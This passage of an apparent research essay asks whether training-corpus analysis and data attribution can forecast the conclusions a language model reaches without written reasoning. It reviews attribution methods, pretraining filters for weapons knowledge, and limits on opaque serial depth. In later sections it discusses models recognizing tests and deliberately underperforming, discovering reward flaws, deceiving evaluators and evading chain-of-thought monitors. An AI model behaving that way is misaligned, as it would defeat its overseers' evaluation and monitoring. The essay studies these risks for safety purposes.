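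The two facts also interact in the opposite way. Deleting all the performer copies causes a 94-point drop, and so does deleting all the marriage copies, but deleting both sets causes the same 94-point drop, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. A full account might also have to include the documents from which the network learned to combine facts.

Repetition would matter less if the ten documents still ranked above everything else in the corpus, because an overseer could then delete the highest-ranked documents together. This partly worked for Dai and colleagues with their 60,000 sentences.

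But repetition can also spoil the ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact. If a fact had 50 documents, they checked how many of them were among the 50 with the highest scores. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share recovered by TRAK, an older relative of TrackStar, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a distinctive name.

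Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss that these methods use. If the model gives a token probability p, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

If the model gives 99 per cent probability to the token that states the fact, the usual loss scales that token's gradient down to one hundredth, so the most important word in the document hardly affects the attribution score. Repetition probably makes this worse by raising that probability. Averaging over all the tokens in a document weakens the signal further.

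To correct this, the researchers used the gradient on the right and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a simple gradient method recovered 100 per cent of the documents in one test with 50 documents per fact, up from 1 per cent. The changes helped less when the model had to apply an invented rule to a new object. On a set of real facts, the new gradient alone also helped TRAK find documents that mattered. When the researchers removed TRAK's top documents and retrained, accuracy dropped by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent using the old gradient.

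Even with better rankings, deleting the top-ranked document alone may change nothing. In these tests, a single document was also enough to state each fact or rule. Yu and colleagues leave inferences from scattered facts to future work.

### Scoring documents as a group

Most researchers score a group of documents by adding up the scores of its members. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this takes little compute because each document needs only one score per question, whatever the size of the group. However, adding up scores ignores how documents interact.

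Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs. For a group S from a corpus of n documents:

effect of removing S ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ I(i, q) + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j)

The first sum is the usual one, and the second covers every pair in the group. The term κ(i, j) measures how similarly the weight shifts from two documents affect the model's loss on the question, so it should be positive for two copies of the same fact.

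To test the formula, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples from the training data of small models, none of them language models, and retrained the models. On all six combinations of model and data, the new estimates ranked the groups more accurately than the simple sum did. The correlation with the true effects rose by up to 0.67.

They did use the formula to choose 5 per cent of a set of fine-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average score on seven tests was 66.9, compared with 57.3 when they added up influence scores and 63.0 when they chose examples at random. Ignoring overlap therefore lowered the scores of a language model too. However, choosing useful training data is a different task from explaining an answer.

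Interactions between pairs of copies account for only part of the redundancy in the Lennon example. When each copy has a 50 per cent chance of teaching the fact, adding the exact interaction for every pair of performer copies raises the predicted loss from 15 points to 45. The true loss is 94 points, and the difference comes from interactions among three, four and five copies.

Accounting for all such interactions quickly becomes impossible. In a corpus of 1,000 documents that includes these ten, there are more than eight trillion groups of five, and only two of them break the inference. Deleting one document at a time, always choosing the deletion that weakens the inference most, may not help, because in the all-or-nothing version the inference doesn't change until all five copies of a fact are gone. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) instead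 trains a separate model to score whole groups directly.

An overseer who suspects which facts a model has combined can search for the documents behind each fact separately, which is much easier because current methods handle single facts better. For example, they could trace "Who performed Imagine?" and "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", use BM25 to find more copies of each fact, and then delete one set and retrain. But the overseer first has to identify Lennon as the bridge between the facts, perhaps by reading the network's hidden states. The network may also store a separate copy of the marriage fact for use as a second step, so the documents that matter for answering the single question may not be the ones that matter most for the inference.

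### Access to the data, the weights and the answer

All these methods need the training text, and all except BM25 and similar searches normally need the model's weights too. Outsiders have neither for most leading models. Even a developer needs a lot of storage. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to hold the compressed gradients for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would take about 3,200 terabytes.

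Some methods also need a record of the training run. They follow a document's effect through every later update, so they don't have to assume that training reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that such methods usually assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. They corrected this and compared the estimates with the true effects of leaving an example out of one update. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion weights, it was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Accuracy also fell as the number of later updates grew, so the estimates may be less accurate for pretraining, where an early document may precede hundreds of thousands of updates.

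Influence functions may be least reliable for the changes that make latent inference possible. Grosse and colleagues expected them to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganizations of a network's representations, because the formula applies only to small shifts around the final weights. A network that suddenly learns to combine facts after long training may be undergoing this kind of change.

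Finally, the formula contains the gradient of a particular answer to a particular question. An overseer can compute this gradient for an answer the model has not given, as Chang and colleagues did for facts their model got wrong, but someone has to think of the question and answer first. So in practice, data attribution is mainly a way to investigate an inference that someone has already seen a model make.

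## Can corpus analysis forecast dangerous latent inferences?

A forecast would be more useful than an investigation after the fact, because a developer could act on it before releasing a model, or even before training one. The forecaster would use a training corpus to predict which of a list of worrying conclusions a model will reach without writing any reasoning steps. Someone would then train the model on that corpus to check the predictions.

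The list of dangerous inferences might include hazardous knowledge that a model could assemble from harmless parts. It might also include the conclusion that someone is testing the model, or that its training rewards something its developers didn't intend.

Neither the work on two-hop questions nor the studies of data filtering tests whether corpus analysis can forecast dangerous latent inferences. The closest results concern harmless facts, and they are not encouraging. Predictions based on Liu and colleagues' document counts did little better on English facts than predicting success every time. OLMo 7B answered 13 of 110 two-hop questions correctly in Yang and colleagues' test, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 88 per cent of them.

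### What an analyst would count

An analyst's choice of what to count depends on how they think latent inference works:

| What the analyst counts | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the things in the conclusion together | Documents that mention both without connecting them | Conclusions that join facts from separate documents |
| Documents that state each fact on its own | Facts the model knows but can't join | Conclusions that rest on many hints, like identifying Paris from distances |
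| Documents that demonstrate the same kind of step | Steps the model can perform but lacks the facts for | Steps that the analyst didn't recognize as the same |

Pair counts fail badly on the questions that Yang and colleagues built to exclude shared documents. Every count is zero, so an analyst would flag none of the questions. Yet GPT-4o usually combined the two facts when it knew both and a country linked them.

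Counting the separate facts would flag these questions, but the analyst would also need to know how often the model joins two facts it knows. Suppose it recalls each fact 90 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o's rate for countries, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.845, or 68 per cent. With its rate for years, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.057, or 5 per cent. Nobody knows which case a hazardous inference would resemble. It might help to count how often the text uses the second fact as the second step of an inference, but the evidence that this matters comes only from small networks.

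Counting demonstrations of a step doesn't account for whether the model knows the facts that the step requires. If the corpus contains many comparisons of quantities, for example, every conclusion that requires a comparison gets the same forecast, whether or not the model knows the quantities. An analyst could combine all three counts, but would need many inferences with known outcomes to decide how much weight to give each.

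### A hundred inferences in ten thousand

Even a good count would raise many false alarms if the model can reach only a few of the conclusions on the list. Suppose the list has 10,000 candidates and the model can reach 100 of them. A screen catches 80 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real screen:

| | Within reach | Out of reach | Total |
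|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 7.5 per cent of the screen's flags are right. The screen classifies 90 per cent of all candidates correctly, but flagging nothing would classify 99 per cent correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge it.

The screen is still informative. A flagged candidate is about 33 times as likely to be within reach as an unflagged one. Evaluators who tested only the flagged candidates would test about a ninth of the total and find four-fifths of the inferences within reach. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the screen would flag 179 candidates, and 45 per cent of them would be within reach.

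The 20 misses are harder to deal with. A lower threshold would catch some of them but also cause more false alarms, and no threshold can catch a conclusion that nobody put on the list.

### Removing hazardous text before training

Filtering hazardous text out of the corpus is the closest practical test of such a forecast, because a developer who removes documents is predicting that the model will lack certain knowledge without them.

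In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with a public test of biology facts that are not dangerous in themselves. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on these topics. A strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a short final stage. A weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some of them.

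| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

On the hazard tests, where chance is 25 per cent, filtering reduced the models to about chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. They stayed about ten points above chance when they could see the alternatives. Test-taking tricks may explain some of that gap, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but some tricks may still work on the remaining questions. The filtered models might also have learned from documents that the filter missed, or inferred some answers from the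 rest of their training text.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still did worse on the hazard test than the original unfiltered model. This suggests that filtering kept the models from learning the knowledge, whereas many other safeguards only suppress it.

The filter's list of terms included general ones such as "bioinformatics", so the filter also removed much of the surrounding science from which a model might have inferred the answers. These results therefore don't show whether a model can infer what a filter removes. A better test of latent inference would remove only the documents that state each fact.

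The filter also produced many false alarms. On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. The share was probably lower in the actual corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier review every flagged document, using a cut-off of 50 per cent probability, it confirmed only about one in nine from the main stage. False alarms matter less for a filter than for a team of evaluators, because removing harmless documents did little damage to the models' other abilities.

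In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one with the flagged documents and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

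Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter, adding a second classifier based on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This classifier had performed best on labelled examples written by language models. But on the real corpus, the two-step filter slightly raised accuracy on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. Forecasters could make the same mistake if they calibrate a screen on invented inferences.

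### A French sentence in an English document

Filtering whole documents may be too coarse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of it. An analyst who sorted those documents by language would have predicted that the model knew no French.

Rathi and Radford compared removing documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models had 1.8 billion weights. They measured how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

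| What the filter removed | Compute an unfiltered model would need |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | About 1/30 |
| Individual tokens | Less than 1/7,000 |

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. This is mildly reassuring, because the gap should have narrowed if larger models were much better at reconstructing medicine from the remaining text. But even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not separate inference from learning from text the filter missed.

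Rathi and Radford could either hide the medical tokens completely or leave them visible but never train the model to predict them. Leaving them visible keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model might then learn about the medical terms from their context. This matters for latent inference because the model could still use a filtered fact to predict other text, even if it was never trained to predict the fact itself.

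### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

Filtered models recover much of their ability when the prompt contains the information they lack. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They tested the models on these questions with and without the relevant abstract. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. The remaining gap may exist because the unfiltered model could draw on both its memory and the prompt.

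O'Brien and colleagues also used circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the network's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood further fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Chen and colleagues left studying how prompts affect their filtered models to future work.

In these tests the abstract contained the answer, so the models only had to read it. The tests don't show whether a model could combine several facts in a prompt to reach a hazardous conclusion that appears in none of them. That is a serious possibility, because current models are much better at combining facts in a prompt than facts they have to recall.

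A forecast based on the training corpus covers what a model could have learned from it, but not the information in the prompt. This limit matters especially for agents, which read web pages, files and messages as they work. If a model infers that someone is testing it, most of the evidence may come from the test itself. Training documents about how researchers test AI would help the model interpret that evidence, but an analyst who searched only the corpus would not see the evidence itself.

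### Secret corpora, synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't search the corpora of most leading models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers say they filter harmful text, but none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything" about their pretraining data. Fortune attributes the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

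An outsider could count documents in a public corpus instead. This might work quite well for well-known facts, since Kandpal and colleagues found that pair counts in different corpora rank facts in much the same order. It would work less well for rare combinations, because a count of zero in one corpus is weak evidence of a count of zero in another. Estimating pair counts from a model's weights hardly works.

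Synthetic text makes even a developer's own counts harder to interpret. Suppose a stronger model reads two documents, infers what follows from them and states the conclusion in text that the developer uses to train a new model. The new model could then recall what it would otherwise have had to infer. The developer can search the synthetic text too, but a forecast based only on the human-written documents would miss the stated conclusion.

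O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to training, expecting them to suppress hazardous knowledge further, but the documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false text familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the test. If so, a document's claims poorly predict what a model gains from it.

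Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, also limits what corpus analysis can forecast. The model learns from attempts it makes during training, so an analyst can't count them beforehand. This matters most for conclusions about flaws in a training signal, because a model may discover such flaws by trial and error even if no document describes them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. It also finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when they predict text better after pretraining, and when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily an overseer can monitor a model, but OpenAI concludes that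 more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models trained on the same documents could therefore differ in which inferences they make without writing them out.

### From trivia to dangerous reasoning

The forecast also assumes that inferences about singers and birthplaces are informative about dangerous ones. Balesni and colleagues call two-hop questions a "toy model" of reasoning and warn that shortcuts can make a model seem more capable than it is, while artificial training can make it seem less capable. They recommend giving agents realistic tasks and measuring whether another model that reads their chain of thought catches misbehaviour.

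This warning is convincing for long plans. A question about the spouse of a song's performer specifies exactly which facts to combine. A model trying to deceive its evaluators would have to decide for itself what was relevant, choose among possible actions and adapt when something went wrong. Success on trivia is weak evidence that it could do all of this without writing out its reasoning.

Trivia questions are more relevant to single conclusions. A model may need only one or two inferences to decide that a task is probably a test, so its failure on longer or more obscure questions offers little reassurance. Trivia experiments can show which features of a corpus affect latent inference, but their success rates shouldn't be used directly to forecast danger.

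### Testing the model instead

The simplest alternative to a forecast is to test the trained model directly. With 10,000 harmless questions that have short answers, an evaluator could test them all and wouldn't need corpus analysis to choose among them. The trained model also already reflects the effects of secret documents, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, so a direct test includes them.

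Direct tests of latent reasoning are hard to interpret. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra got at least 98 per cent right on ten of its 37 sets of tasks, so there were too few hard tasks to find its limit. On the tasks with short answers, the best single estimate of its time horizon was 2.5 hours. That fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

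Test results also depend on the prompt. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. A model may therefore fail a test only because the evaluator used the wrong prompt. A failure is also less informative if the model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms.

Predicting particular conclusions should be harder than predicting a single overall number such as the time horizon, and even forecasts of the time horizon can fail quickly. Using data up to April 2026, Redwood Research predicted a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra probably passed the first figure, and perhaps the second, in September 2026. At the predicted rate of one doubling every 373 days, getting from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would have taken roughly two to four years.

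### Opaque serial depth

Another approach sets an upper limit on a model's unwritten reasoning from its design alone. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this limit as the longest chain of operations a model can perform between one readable output and the next.

One way to measure a network's depth is to rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then takes two steps, because the circuit adds two pairs at the same time and then adds the results. Adding a thousand numbers takes ten steps. A wide network can perform a huge number of operations with little depth, because depth counts only operations that have to wait for earlier ones.

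Formally, the depth of a function f is:

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

The definition limits the size of the circuit because an enormous table of answers could otherwise replace almost any calculation. Finding the best circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length.

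Depth grows very differently in different designs:

| Design | How the depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | In proportion to the number of layers, and only slowly with text length |
| Network that passes a hidden state from token to token | In proportion to the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Network that feeds hidden states back instead of writing steps | In proportion to the number of layers times the number of unwritten steps |
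| Network with a lasting memory that people can't read | Without limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, specify what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. Its tokens must keep the kind of meaning they had in that material, so developers can't add new symbols for unwritten thoughts or train the model to use ordinary words as a code for its hidden states. An earlier version from Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

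depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of values in a hidden state, length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a length of 8,192 tokens has a depth of about 32 × (48 + 13 + 17), or 2,496. Doubling the length adds only 32 to the depth. Running all the layers twice gives 4,992, and feeding hidden states back through 1,000 unwritten steps gives about 2.5 million. These figures aren't comparable with the Gemma bounds, because the two methods allow different basic operations.

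A developer can calculate this depth before training and without searching a corpus. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so a switch to millions would be a clear warning. However, Redwood Research thinks the measure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of long chains of very small operations. The measure also doesn't account for ordinary reinforcement learning, even when that training makes the written reasoning illegible.

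Astra illustrates why a limit on depth does not predict what a model can do. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved the model's performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who replied to such concerns that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, a modest change in depth accompanied a large change in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research considers greater depth a plausible contributor, and looping could matter more than the added depth suggests. In any case, depth limits how much unseen reasoning a model can do, but it does not indicate which conclusions the model can reach.

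### Where document counts could help

Document counts could help forecast dangerous latent inferences because they concern particular facts. A developer could use them before training to choose what to filter. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or exploit its rewards, since a model might learn such strategies through out-of-context reasoning. They also propose using influence functions to find text that a classifier would miss. They did not test either idea in their study.

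After training, counts could help evaluators decide what to test first. This is worthwhile when an expert has to write and grade each question, or when a realistic test of an agent takes days. The screen with 1,070 flags would then save a lot of work, although evaluators should also test a random sample of the unflagged candidates to estimate how many it misses.

Counts could also help explain the result of a direct test. If a model reaches a worrying conclusion that a careful search doesn't find in the corpus, it may be able to reach similar conclusions that nobody has tested. If the model doesn't reach the conclusion, a search can show whether the corpus contained the necessary facts. If those facts were missing, evaluators should repeat the test with them in the prompt before treating the failure as reassuring.

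Researchers could test the forecast on a model with a public corpus, using a harmless subject such as medicine. They would choose several thousand conclusions, use the documents alone to record a prediction for each, and only then ask the model to answer without writing any steps. They should compare the predictions with a simple alternative, such as ranking the conclusions by how well known the entities are or how often a smaller model gets them right. If document counts didn't predict the answers better than these rankings, developers would do better to spend the effort on direct tests.
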